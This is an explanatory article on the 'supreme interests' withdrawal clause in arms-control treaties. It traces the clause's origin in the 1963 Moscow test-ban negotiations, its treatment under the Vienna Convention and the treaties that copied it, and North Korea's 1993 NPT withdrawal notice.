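# Withdrawal clauses in arms-control treaties: the "supreme interests" exit and its use in AI agreements

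## What a withdrawal clause says and what treaty law adds

A withdrawal clause is the article of a treaty that says when and how a party may leave. Most major arms-control treaties since the 1960s have one, and most say in nearly the same words that a state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests". American, British and Soviet negotiators settled that wording in Moscow in July 1963, for the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Later drafters copied it into agreements on nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons, and lately into draft treaties to limit AI development. The United States relied on this wording to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, as did North Korea a year later to leave the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT).

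The state that wants to leave decides whether it has met the standard for withdrawal, even though the words "extraordinary" and "supreme" suggest a strict one. How far the clause restrains a state depends on a few phrases in it and on the general law of treaties.

### The standard clause, phrase by phrase

The original is Article IV of the 1963 Test Ban Treaty. In the Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), an unofficial copy of the text, each party has a right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty" if it "decides that extraordinary events" connected with what the treaty covers have jeopardized "the supreme interests of its country". It must tell the other parties three months ahead. (For short: the standard clause, a name that covers the later copies too.)

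The words about national sovereignty probably add little to the right to withdraw, which would exist without them. A government that wants full discretion can cite them to argue that the decision belongs to it alone. Others can reply that joining a treaty and agreeing to conditions on leaving it are also exercises of sovereignty.

The key words are "if it decides that", which make the condition self-judging, meaning that the state relying on it decides for itself whether it holds. Grammatically, the decision covers everything after "that", including whether the events were extraordinary, whether they had to do with the treaty, and whether they put supreme interests at risk. Had the drafters written "if extraordinary events have jeopardized", other parties could have disputed the facts. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft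 from the Atlantic to the Urals, contains both kinds of condition. Its Article XIX, in the British treaty-series text at FCDO (1993), has the standard clause and a separate right to leave if another party builds up weapons outside the treaty's limits "in such proportions as to pose an obvious threat to the balance of forces". The second provision does not include "if it decides", so a state using it would have to point to an actual weapons buildup.

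Domestic law determines who can decide, on a state's behalf, that its supreme interests are in jeopardy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* explains that, for the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty between Washington and Moscow, an American president can make that decision and send the withdrawal notice without consulting Congress.

None of the treaties defines "extraordinary events". The events must "have jeopardized" the state's interests, so a purely future danger fits badly, although a government can nearly always describe a growing threat as a present one. The events don't have to involve anyone's misconduct. In August 1995, while the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) was still being negotiated, President Clinton said that if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy could no longer certify high confidence in the safety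 or reliability of a weapon type critical to deterrence, he would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw under the "supreme national interests" right and resume testing. Withdrawal in that case would rest on a finding by American officials about American warheads and would not require any action by another country. The American article-by-article analysis of the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, quotes Clinton's statement in its commentary on the withdrawal clause.

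The only limit on what kind of event can justify withdrawal is that it must relate to the treaty's subject matter. A tariff dispute, for example, would not on its face justify leaving a ban on nuclear tests. How much this limit excludes depends on how broadly the subject is defined. If the NPT's subject is the spread of nuclear weapons, a neighbor's conventional build-up is unrelated to it. But if the subject includes every threat that nuclear weapons might deter, almost anything that affects a state's security is related.

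"Supreme interests" has no definition either. The word "supreme" implies something graver than ordinary security interests, such as national survival. The 1963 text refers to the interests of the "country", which gives a lawyer some room to argue that a government's own survival in office does not qualify. The bilateral treaties omit "country" and refer only to "its supreme interests".

A withdrawing state must also give notice. The treaty still binds it during the notice period, which runs from the announcement of withdrawal until the withdrawal takes effect. The 1963 treaty required notice only to the other parties. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) compare the two texts and show that the NPT's drafters took over the 1963 wording and added that notice must also go to the United Nations Security Council and include a statement of the extraordinary events. The Security Council is the only recipient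 with the power to impose sanctions in response to a withdrawal.

That second addition, the statement of reasons, appears in every later copy of the standard clause in the table below. In the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the statement covers the events that the departing state "regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests". The statement is therefore self-judging too, and it does not have to meet any standard of detail or evidence. *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, written by the Swedish arms-control lawyer Ahlström for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, examines the American exit of 2002 and the North Korean exit of 2003. It concludes that the duty to explain moderated neither, and finds none of the two governments' arguments persuasive.

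### How the treaties differ

The trigger barely changes over half a century. What varies is the time, the audience and, in a few cases, what happens next.

| Treaty and article | Trigger | Notice period | Who receives notice | Duty to give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test Ban Treaty (1963), IV | Standard clause | 3 months | All other parties | No |
| NPT (1968), X | Standard clause | 3 months | All other parties; UN Security Council | Yes |
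| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), XIII | Standard clause | 3 months | All other parties; UN Security Council | Yes |
| ABM Treaty (1972), XV | Standard clause | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
| INF Treaty (1987), XV | Standard clause | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
| CFE Treaty (1990), XIX | Standard clause; also another party's build-up of weapons outside the limits | At least 150 days | Depositary; all other parties | Yes |
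| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), XVI | Standard clause | 90 days | All other parties; Executive Council; Depositary; UN Security Council | Yes |
| CTBT (1996), IX | Standard clause | 6 months | All other parties; Executive Council; Depositary; UN Security Council | Yes |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997), 20 | None: the right to leave has no condition | 6 months from the Depositary's receipt, longer during armed conflict | All other parties; Depositary; UN Security Council | Yes, a "full explanation" |
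| New START (2010), XIV | Standard clause | 3 months from receipt, unless the notice sets a later date | The other party | Yes |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017), 17 | Standard clause | 12 months from the Depositary's receipt, longer during armed conflict | Depositary | Yes |

(The Depositary is the government or official that keeps the original treaty and passes on notices. The Executive Council is the smaller governing body of the organization that runs the treaty.)

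Secondary accounts sometimes mistakenly give the NPT's notice period as six months, which is the period in the bilateral missile treaties, as the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) and the INF text at the Reagan Library (1987) show. The periods follow no obvious rule. In 1972, the Biological Weapons Convention set three months and the ABM Treaty set six. Two decades later, the Chemical Weapons Convention set 90 days.

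When a treaty has only two parties, one party's withdrawal ends it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, explicitly provided that it "shall terminate" three months after the other side receives a withdrawal notice ("The World and Japan" Database, 2010). Neither side ever sent one. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) records that New START reached the end of its term on February 5, 2026.

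Under the CFE Treaty, a notice of withdrawal also requires the Depositary to convene a conference of all parties within 21 days to consider "questions relating to the withdrawal". The conference cannot block the withdrawal, but it gives the remaining parties more than four months to bargain.

A few treaties address a state's obligations after its notice period ends. Article XVI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, preserves a departing state's duties under other rules of international law, and names the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids the use of chemical weapons in war. This is a simple example of a post-exit duty, an obligation that continues or begins once a state has left. The article creates no new obligations, so a state outside the Protocol would not become bound by it on leaving the Convention. The Centre for International Law's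 *2017 TPNW* (2017), the text of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, has a stricter rule, which also appears in the Mine Ban Convention. A state that is in an armed conflict when its notice period ends stays bound until the conflict is over.

### What the Vienna Convention adds

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplements individual withdrawal clauses with general rules on how states make, interpret and end treaties. It does not cover treaties older than itself, and the United States has never ratified it. Governments still invoke its main rules as customary law, which binds all states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* reproduces the notes that parties to the CFE Treaty have sent to the Netherlands, its Depositary. When Russia announced in 2007 that it would stop applying the treaty, the United States objected on the basis of customary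 law "as reflected in" the Convention. Italy used similar wording in 2023.

Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty at any time if all the parties consent, or as the treaty itself provides. The second rule makes the standard clause a lawful exit. Critics of a withdrawal often invoke *pacta sunt servanda*, the principle that states must honor their agreements in good faith. Ahlström answers that the clause is part of the agreement, so a state that uses it does not violate the principle.

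Under Article 56, states are presumed unable to withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. A state can overcome that presumption by showing that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or that the nature of the treaty implies it, and must then give at least twelve months' notice. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer 2010) counts this presumption among the substantive limits on exit. Drafters who leave out the clause because it looks like a loophole therefore make the treaty harder to leave, which may make fewer states willing to sign it.

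Article 60 covers material breach, which means either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend it in whole or in part. Suspension means ceasing to perform the duties while remaining a party. In a multilateral treaty, the other parties may suspend or terminate the treaty by unanimous agreement, either toward the violator alone or among all parties. A single state may only suspend, and only in two cases. It may suspend toward the violator if the breach specially affects it, and it may suspend its own obligations toward all parties if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party". The International Law Commission, the UN body that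 drafted these articles, had disarmament treaties in mind for that last rule, since a state that keeps its limits while a rival ignores them may be in danger.

In October 2023, Belarus cited Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to suspend the CFE Treaty toward Poland and the Czech Republic only. Poland objected. In June 2024, Belarus cited the article again to suspend the treaty as a whole.

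Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances, is far narrower than the standard withdrawal clause, though the two look similar at first. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state whose own breach brought about the change cannot rely on it. In 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held, in a case between Hungary and Slovakia over a treaty on dams, that the plea could succeed only in exceptional cases. Under the standard clause, a state needs only its own decision. Several CFE members based their 2023 suspensions on Article 62, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its withdrawal from the treaty. Germany also used language from the withdrawal clause, even though it was only suspending the treaty, stating that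 events "of an extraordinary character" had adversely affected its "supreme interests".

A state that relies on Article 60 or 62 must also follow the procedure in Article 65. It must tell the other parties what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. It may go ahead if no party objects; otherwise, the parties must seek a settlement by peaceful means. Portugal followed these steps closely. It sent its notice on November 24, 2023, and the Depositary circulated it four days later. Three months passed without an objection, and Portugal's suspension took effect on February 29, 2024. Bulgaria claimed special urgency and gave one day's notice. A state leaving under a treaty's own withdrawal clause normally follows the steps in that clause instead, and much of the clause's appeal is that objections can't delay the withdrawal.

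Under Article 70, unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect. Withdrawal does not affect any "right, obligation or legal situation" that performance of the treaty created before then. Helfer infers that the state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. If a government breaks a treaty in June, gives three months' notice in July and leaves in October, it is still legally responsible for the June violation and for any it commits during the notice period. It is much less clear whether goods a state acquired because it was a member, such as a reactor imported on a promise of peaceful use, count as a "legal situation" that outlasts membership.

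### Is the decision open to review?

On a literal reading, a state meets the condition by deciding that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, whatever other states think of those events. Much in the text supports this reading. The self-judging words govern the whole condition and recur in the statement of reasons, and the CFE drafters evidently knew how to write an objective trigger when they wanted one. A nuclear power would also be unlikely to sign a treaty that let others judge what its survival required.

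The main objection comes from the international lawyer Egon Schwelb. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, a law-journal note that takes Schwelb's side, quotes the argument that the parties cannot have meant to abandon *pacta sunt servanda* for "the anarchic idea of the unfettered right" of a state to free itself. Schwelb conceded that the clause is subject to "auto-interpretation", meaning that each party interprets it for itself, but held that "the decision must nevertheless be made in good faith". Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, likewise say the NPT right is "not unconditional". Both sides accept that the departing state decides, so they disagree less than the rhetoric suggests. They differ over whether a purported decision under the clause can fail to count as one.

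International rulings on similar wording tend to support Schwelb's view. In 2008 the ICJ examined a treaty between Djibouti and France that let a state refuse judicial assistance if it considered that helping would harm its essential interests. The Court accepted that this gave France very considerable discretion, but held that the duty of good faith still applied. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel reviewed Russia's use of an exception for measures a state "considers necessary" to its security. The panel largely let Russia judge what was necessary, but decided for itself whether an emergency existed. A tribunal could apply the good-faith requirement to the standard withdrawal clause more easily than it could review whether the events existed, because "if it decides" also covers their existence.

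Good faith would most clearly exclude pretext. A government that wants to sell a forbidden technology and cites a foreign threat it does not believe in has not made the decision the clause describes. Good faith should also exclude events unrelated to the treaty's subject and, arguably, conditions that everyone knew about when the state joined. A harder case is a state that violates a treaty, incurs sanctions, and then cites the sanctions as the extraordinary event. Article 62 expressly bars a state from profiting from its own breach, but the standard clause does not, so good faith would have to supply that bar.

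A withdrawal based on an honest error would pass, and so would one based on sincere but excessive alarm. Clinton's 1995 scenario probably passes too, because it concerned what the treaty would forbid and he announced it beforehand. But the certification that could allow withdrawal would have come from two members of his own cabinet.

All this makes the statement of reasons more useful than its record suggests. Good faith depends on motive, which other governments can test only by comparing a state's stated reasons with its actions. The 1963 treaty lets a state leave without giving reasons. Schwelb's formula does not settle whether a withdrawal in bad faith is void or merely wrongful. If it is void, the state is still a party and everything it does afterward can be a new breach. If it is merely wrongful, the treaty no longer binds the state, though the other parties have a claim against it.

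There is also no obvious body to rule on whether a withdrawal is justified. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and the NPT have no article on settling disputes. The ABM, INF and New START treaties each set up a commission of the two parties, with no third member to break a tie. The CFE Treaty's Joint Consultative Group may take up disputes but acts by consensus, so the departing state can block any finding against it. Under the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, the parties to a dispute settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the meeting of member states can offer its good offices.

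The CTBT goes furthest toward court review. Under Article VI, in the text at Justice Canada, the parties to a dispute can take it to the ICJ if they all agree. The treaty's Conference or Executive Council can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion, if the UN General Assembly authorizes the request. A departing state could not block such a request by itself, but the opinion would not be binding. The Vienna Convention adds little. Its dispute procedure gives the ICJ compulsory jurisdiction only over whether a treaty conflicts with a peremptory norm, one of the few rules from which no treaty may depart. Other disputes about ending a treaty go to a conciliation commission, whose report is not binding either. No international court has yet ruled on a withdrawal under the standard clause.

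## The 1963 Test Ban Treaty and the origin of the wording

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the best-known interwar arms-control treaty, let a state leave without giving a reason. It limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It was to run until the end of 1936 and continue after that unless one of the five gave two years' notice, which would end it for all. Japan, which wanted a navy as large as the American and British ones, gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed on December 31, 1936.

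The clause required two years' notice but no reasons. A battleship took three years or more to build, so this notice gave rivals a fair chance to respond. A power that felt endangered sooner could call a conference under Article XXI to reconsider the terms, if it judged that a change of circumstances had materially affected its naval security. That judgment alone did not release it from the treaty.

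### The Anglo-American draft of August 1962

From late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refrained from nuclear testing, though no treaty required them to. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a device within two days. On August 27, 1962, the United States and Britain submitted two draft treaties to the disarmament conference in Geneva. One banned all nuclear tests, and the other banned only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Both listed the grounds on which a party could withdraw.

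Arthur Dean, the American delegate, went through the drafts the next day. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962), the partial ban had three grounds. A party could leave if it believed that another party had violated the treaty. It could leave if a state outside the treaty had tested a nuclear weapon and it deemed the test a danger to its security. And it could leave over a dangerous explosion that nobody could attribute. (The comprehensive draft added a fourth ground, for failures of on-site inspection.)

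A state with such a ground still had to ask for a conference of the parties and explain itself there. The conference was to "assess the significance of the situation" (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005, *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*), but it could not forbid the withdrawal. The state could give notice once the conference ended or sixty days after asking for it, whichever came first, and under the comprehensive draft it then had to wait at least sixty more days. A government that asked for a conference on March 10 could therefore be out by July 8, even if the conference had not ended. Dean said the procedure was meant to make any withdrawal "a most serious act".

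This draft was already largely self-judging, because the departing state decided whether it believed a violation had occurred and whether a test threatened its security. But the draft limited the kind of event that could justify withdrawal, which in practice had to be a nuclear explosion. A crisis over Berlin, for example, would not have qualified. Other governments could detect explosions with their own instruments, so they could check at least part of the departing state's claim.

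### Eight days in Moscow

The Americans and British brought the partial draft to Moscow in July 1963. Averell Harriman led the talks for the United States, Lord Hailsham for Britain, and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko for the Soviet Union. At the first meeting, on July 15, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, handed over his own draft, which mentioned France. France had been testing since 1960 and was not at the talks. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev agreed to drop the reference but reserved the Soviet position in case France stayed out, and would not say what the reservation meant. Harriman then raised China, which was working on a bomb and had fallen out with Moscow. Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa.

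On July 16, Gromyko asked that the treaty have no withdrawal clause. Harriman reported in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that Gromyko accepted that any government might have in mind situations that would change its position, but wondered why the treaty should "relish this possibility" in public. Hailsham sympathized, saying it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage. But Moscow had reserved its position on France, and others had worries too. Hailsham, a lawyer, thought it better to write such things down, and warned that without a notice requirement a party might leave suddenly.

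They also discussed leaving out the withdrawal clause and having each government publish its own reservations. Harriman feared that the Senate would then think of many more reservations, including some the Soviet Union would dislike. He asked instead for a formula that named no country but was broad enough to cover all the American reservations, especially the one about Chinese testing. Three days later, he objected that the Soviet formula was too broad.

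On July 17 Harriman tried calling the withdrawal clause a "duration clause". Harriman and Fisher give its text in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*. It began with the parties' expectation that the treaty would last indefinitely and that all states would join. A party could reconsider its participation if another party failed to observe the treaty or if any other state did what the treaty forbade. It had to consult the other parties and give at least 60 days' notice, and the notice was valid only if given between 60 and 120 days after the event. This gave a government a two-month cooling-off period, then two months to give notice before it lost the right to leave over that event.

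The Americans had themselves reduced the conference proposed in 1962 to "consulting". Their draft also allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, if all three original parties agreed. Gromyko wanted that article removed as well, and Harriman offered to give it up in return for a withdrawal clause. According to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, Gromyko asked whether the Senate might really object to a treaty without one, and Harriman replied that this was an understatement and that approval might be impossible. Hailsham expected the British Parliament to object to any secret understandings about withdrawal.

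On July 18, Gromyko asked whether Harriman could now do without the clause. Harriman said that Washington considered it "absolutely essential" for ratification and that the Senate would otherwise attach a reservation more troublesome to Moscow than any clause. Gromyko then read out a Soviet counteroffer, which let a state withdraw on 90 days' notice over "extraordinary circumstances" that did not have to be related to nuclear testing. According to the State Department's *Telegram 211 from Moscow, July 18*, Gromyko recommended it because it did not refer to "violators" and treated withdrawal as simply an exercise of sovereignty. Harriman initially found the proposal very interesting.

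Washington did not accept the broad withdrawal clause. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* records a complaint that the delegation had caught "pact fever". George Ball, the under secretary of state, doubted that the Senate would approve the clause, because senators would conclude that a commitment meant nothing if a state could withdraw from it for reasons unrelated to testing. He added that Moscow had justified resuming its tests in 1961 in roughly the same terms. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought that the Russians wanted a treaty and would accept the American wording if Washington waited.

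On Friday, July 19, Harriman said that extraordinary circumstances "might be almost anything" and asked to replace the phrase with a reference to a nuclear explosion in one of the prohibited environments, according to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*. He also wanted what the cable calls a statute of limitations, so that no state could leave over an explosion in the distant past. The cable mentions a "nine-month notification period" too, which Harriman was willing to lengthen or shorten. This could mean nine months' warning before leaving, but it is more likely the time limit itself, a period after the explosion within which a state had to give notice. Washington was complaining that the Soviet text allowed exit on 90 days' notice, and Harriman's own draft two days earlier had combined a short notice period with a deadline for giving notice.

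Gromyko rejected the reference to a nuclear explosion. He said it was wrong to point a finger at a possible violator, even an unnamed one, and that any state that felt compelled to leave was free to do so anyway. Harriman tried to reassure him by explaining that someone outside the three governments could cause the explosion. That probably made matters worse. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who later helped negotiate the NPT, and his American co-author George Bunn write that Gromyko wanted to avoid any hint to China that the treaty was written with its future actions in mind. Hailsham finally asked whether the Soviets would object to any mention of a nuclear event, even in words that implied no violation. "Yes, indeed!" said Gromyko. He added that broader language would cover explosions, and that all of them would understand it referred to explosions.

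Washington told Harriman to hold his position. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk called the Soviet version a "totally illusory arrangement" and supplied an argument for the next session. He distinguished the power to abrogate a treaty from the right to withdraw from it. A state always has the power to abrogate if its supreme national interest is in jeopardy. It has the right to withdraw only if another party violates the treaty, if international law recognizes some exception, or if the treaty provides for withdrawal. A withdrawal clause therefore doesn't reduce a state's sovereignty, and it lets the state leave without breaking its word. This answers Gromyko's case for having no clause, but it doesn't settle how broad the clause should be.

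On Saturday, July 20, Harriman offered to drop every suggestion of a violation if the text could still refer to a nuclear explosion. Gromyko shifted his position and proposed instead to add that the extraordinary circumstances must be "related to the contents of the treaty", in the words of the State Department's *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*. Hailsham called this a substantial improvement, and Harriman referred the proposal to Washington.

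It fell well short of what Harriman had asked for, but it met Ball's objection to withdrawal for reasons unconnected with the treaty. At a meeting in Washington on Sunday, CIA director John McCone said that a clause related to the treaty's content, with 60 to 90 days' notice, was acceptable, and that he preferred the shorter period. McCone's notes, in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), describe general agreement that the negotiations were going reasonably well.

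On Monday, July 22, only the translation remained unsettled. Harriman suggested keeping the Russian text and changing the English, replacing "contents" with "subject matter" and "extraordinary circumstances" with "extraordinary events". Gromyko agreed, according to the State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*.

The new English is a little narrower, because an event happens at a particular moment, while circumstances can build up over years or persist. But the British treaty-series text at FCDO (1964) makes the English and Russian versions equally authentic, so a government that wanted to leave over a long-standing condition could point to the Russian. Harriman had secured a change in the English wording, which senators would read, without binding Moscow to anything new.

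### What the vagueness was for

Both sides wanted to be free to respond to a country outside the negotiations that neither wanted to name. For the Americans, that country was China. The final wording covered a Chinese test and went further than Harriman's rejected amendments, which would have made the United States wait for an explosion before withdrawing. The standard clause arguably let it withdraw based on intelligence that China was about to test.

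The Soviet Union was concerned about France, an American ally that might go on testing while Moscow could not. Gromyko said again on July 22 that the Soviet government would want to re-examine the situation if France refused to join and kept testing, and he reserved the right to say so formally. Harriman reported in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23* that Gromyko, in a private talk afterward, expected such a statement before the treaty entered into force but had no text yet. According to a note to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, Washington answered that a Soviet statement about France would oblige the United States to make a similar one about China.

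Moscow also had reasons to keep any mention of China out of the text. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev hoped to get nearly every country to join, leaving China isolated in front of the developing nations whose support both communist powers wanted. Harriman thought the theory was still too vague to act on. If he was right, a clause that treated China as the expected offender would have undermined this effort by letting Peking present the treaty as aimed at China.

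The phrase "national sovereignty" may have had a separate purpose. *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law* (Schwelb, 1964) cites a German commentator, Wilhelm Cornides, who thought the Russians must have had the two Germanies in mind. East Germany signed the treaty in Moscow, though the West did not recognize it as a state. A clause under which every party exercises its "national sovereignty" implied that East Germany was sovereign.

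The Senate's part is harder to assess, because most of the evidence consists of officials predicting what senators would do. Those predictions also helped Harriman in the negotiations, but they were not invented, since the treaty needed 67 votes and Kennedy's advisers made the same forecasts among themselves. The administration told Moscow that the Senate wanted a narrow clause so that the treaty would look like a real commitment, but it also had to assure senators that the United States could withdraw. The final text was better suited to reassuring senators. Rusk told the Foreign Relations Committee in August that in deciding to withdraw the United States need "answer to no tribunal and to no authority other than our own conscience". Schwelb, who elsewhere insisted on good faith, accepted this as a description of Article IV. The Senate approved the treaty on September 24, by 80 votes to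 19.

### What dropped out

The clause that negotiators initialed on July 25, printed in Hansard (1963), no longer included the conference, the duty to consult, or the time limit on old events. It also dropped the duty to give reasons. Bunn and Timerbaev write in one passage that the compromise kept this duty, but a later passage of theirs is correct. The mistake may come from Gromyko, who repeatedly said in Moscow that a withdrawing state would be free to explain its motives, though the treaty did not require it to.

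The Soviets were only partly responsible for these changes. Gromyko refused the reference to explosions, and the time limit was dropped with it. But the Americans had already given up the conference, and the explanation that went with it, in their own draft of July 17, before they had seen any Soviet wording. According to the cable's summary of his July 19 amendments, Harriman did not ask for either one back. He cared about what could justify withdrawal and spent little effort on what a state had to do when withdrawing. In hindsight that looks like the wrong priority. The Soviets might have found a duty to explain easier to accept than a list of grounds, since it implies no accusation.

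The shared understanding of the clause was also lost. The three governments knew that "extraordinary events" meant nuclear explosions by somebody else, because Gromyko had told the other two. His explanation went into a secret telegram, so more than a hundred other governments signed the treaty knowing only its text. Later treaties copied the wording without any agreement on what the typical event would be.

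### The clause since 1963

The treaty entered into force on October 10, 1963, and no state is known to have withdrawn from it. The events listed in the 1962 draft soon occurred. China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere on October 16, 1964, almost exactly the case Harriman had worried about. In January 1965, a Soviet underground explosion released radioactive debris that drifted beyond Soviet borders, which the treaty forbids, and the United States complained but did not withdraw.

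China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. France resumed atmospheric tests in 1966, in the Pacific, and continued until 1974. The National Security Archive, introducing a collection of declassified documents, refers to Chinese and French "defiance of the treaty". That is a fair political description, but neither country ever signed, as *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* notes, so neither could breach the treaty. Other governments protested, and Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973. They had to argue from general international law because the treaty did not bind France. The Court closed the cases in December 1974 without ruling on whether the tests were lawful, holding that France had bound itself by its public promises to stop. The Soviet Union never acted on its reservation about France, nor the United States on its fears about China.

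This record is weak evidence of whether the clause restrained anyone, because the parties had little to gain by leaving. They could still test underground, and did so hundreds of times. They could also legally stay ready to test in the open. Dean had told the Geneva conference in 1962 that neither draft would forbid preparations, and Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the United States would keep the ability to resume atmospheric tests quickly. A government with a device and a test site ready could have given notice of withdrawal and tested three months later.

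## North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1993 to 2003

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state that withdraws ends both the promise and the inspections, so other governments have more to fear from its exit than from an exit from the test ban. North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, first in 1993 and again in 2003.

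### What the drafters added and what they turned down

The United States proposed the NPT's two additions to the 1963 wording, notice to the Security Council and a statement of reasons. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat whose 1980 history of the treaty has the fullest account of the talks, traces both to the American draft presented in Geneva on August 17, 1965. The American delegate said that year that the additions would put "an additional brake on hasty withdrawal action" and leave the right to withdraw intact. The Soviet draft of September 1965 repeated the 1963 clause. When the two governments submitted identical drafts in August 1967, they used the American version, and every attempt to amend it failed.

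Some of the states that were to give up nuclear weapons wanted a narrower right to withdraw. Egypt argued that withdrawal should not be "a matter of absolute discretionary power" and should depend on a violation by another party, or on one state supplying nuclear weapons to another. This speech is closer to a criticism of the draft, which left the decision to the departing state, although Bunn and Timerbaev cite it as support. Burma wanted to add the nuclear powers' failure to pursue disarmament in good faith as a ground for withdrawal, which would have worried those powers more. Sweden thought the existing wording might already cover a blatant failure of that kind. None of these three states proposed a formal amendment.

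Brazil and Nigeria both proposed making withdrawal easier. Brazil wanted to let a state leave over circumstances that "have arisen or may arise" and that "may affect" its supreme interests. The Polish delegate objected that a government could then withdraw based on a hypothesis, and the American delegate agreed. In November 1967, Nigeria proposed allowing withdrawal if the treaty's aims "are being frustrated" or if some state's refusal to join had upset the regional balance of power. Canada found the first ground too open to interpretation and said that a government worried about a neighbor could delay its own ratification. Nigeria tried again in March 1968, proposing to allow withdrawal over "important international developments" that were likely to harm a state's "national interests". The Geneva committee was about to adjourn, and the General Assembly hardly discussed the idea.

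Romania wanted to delete the requirement that a withdrawing state give its reasons, which it considered a government's own business. The Soviet delegate replied that nobody could explain a withdrawal better than the state making it, and that having to explain would make a government consider world opinion before withdrawing. Brazil objected to notifying the Security Council because some Council members might never join the treaty. Both superpowers answered that the Council was responsible for international peace whatever treaties its members had signed.

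Neither superpower defined "extraordinary events". Rusk had told senators in 1963 that both sides wanted the flexibility, and in 1968 he said that the outbreak of war or the dissolution of NATO might qualify. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, explain the NATO example. West Germany and Italy were reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons forever, and the open wording let them assume they could leave the treaty if the alliance protecting them dissolved. Moscow is unlikely to have accepted a text that listed the end of NATO as a reason for West Germany to seek nuclear weapons.

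Nearly all the cases the drafters discussed involved a law-abiding state leaving because of something another state had done. Nielsen and Simpson find little sign that anyone planned for other kinds of withdrawal. More than a decade before North Korea's first notice of withdrawal, Shaker recognized that only the reactions of the other parties and any action the Security Council chose to take would limit a state leaving in bad faith.

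### The notice of March 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, at Moscow's urging, but did not accept inspections until 1992. At Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, IAEA inspectors found evidence that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. They asked to visit two other sites where they suspected it kept nuclear waste, which might show how much fuel it had processed. North Korea refused, calling them military sites. In February 1993, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, invoked the "special inspection" procedure in North Korea's safeguards agreement, the inspection agreement that the NPT requires each non-nuclear party to make with the IAEA. The agency's Board of Governors backed Blix on February 25. On March 12, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

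North Korea gave two reasons for deciding to withdraw: a large American and South Korean military exercise called Team Spirit, and the "lack of impartiality" of the inspectors.

The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's three depositaries, answered North Korea's notice on April 1. In the statement attached to the Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General* (1993), they questioned whether the events North Korea cited were extraordinary and related to the treaty's subject matter. They also recalled that they had given North Korea security assurances as a non-nuclear party. They did not call the notice invalid but urged North Korea to retract it, which suggests they expected it to take effect otherwise.

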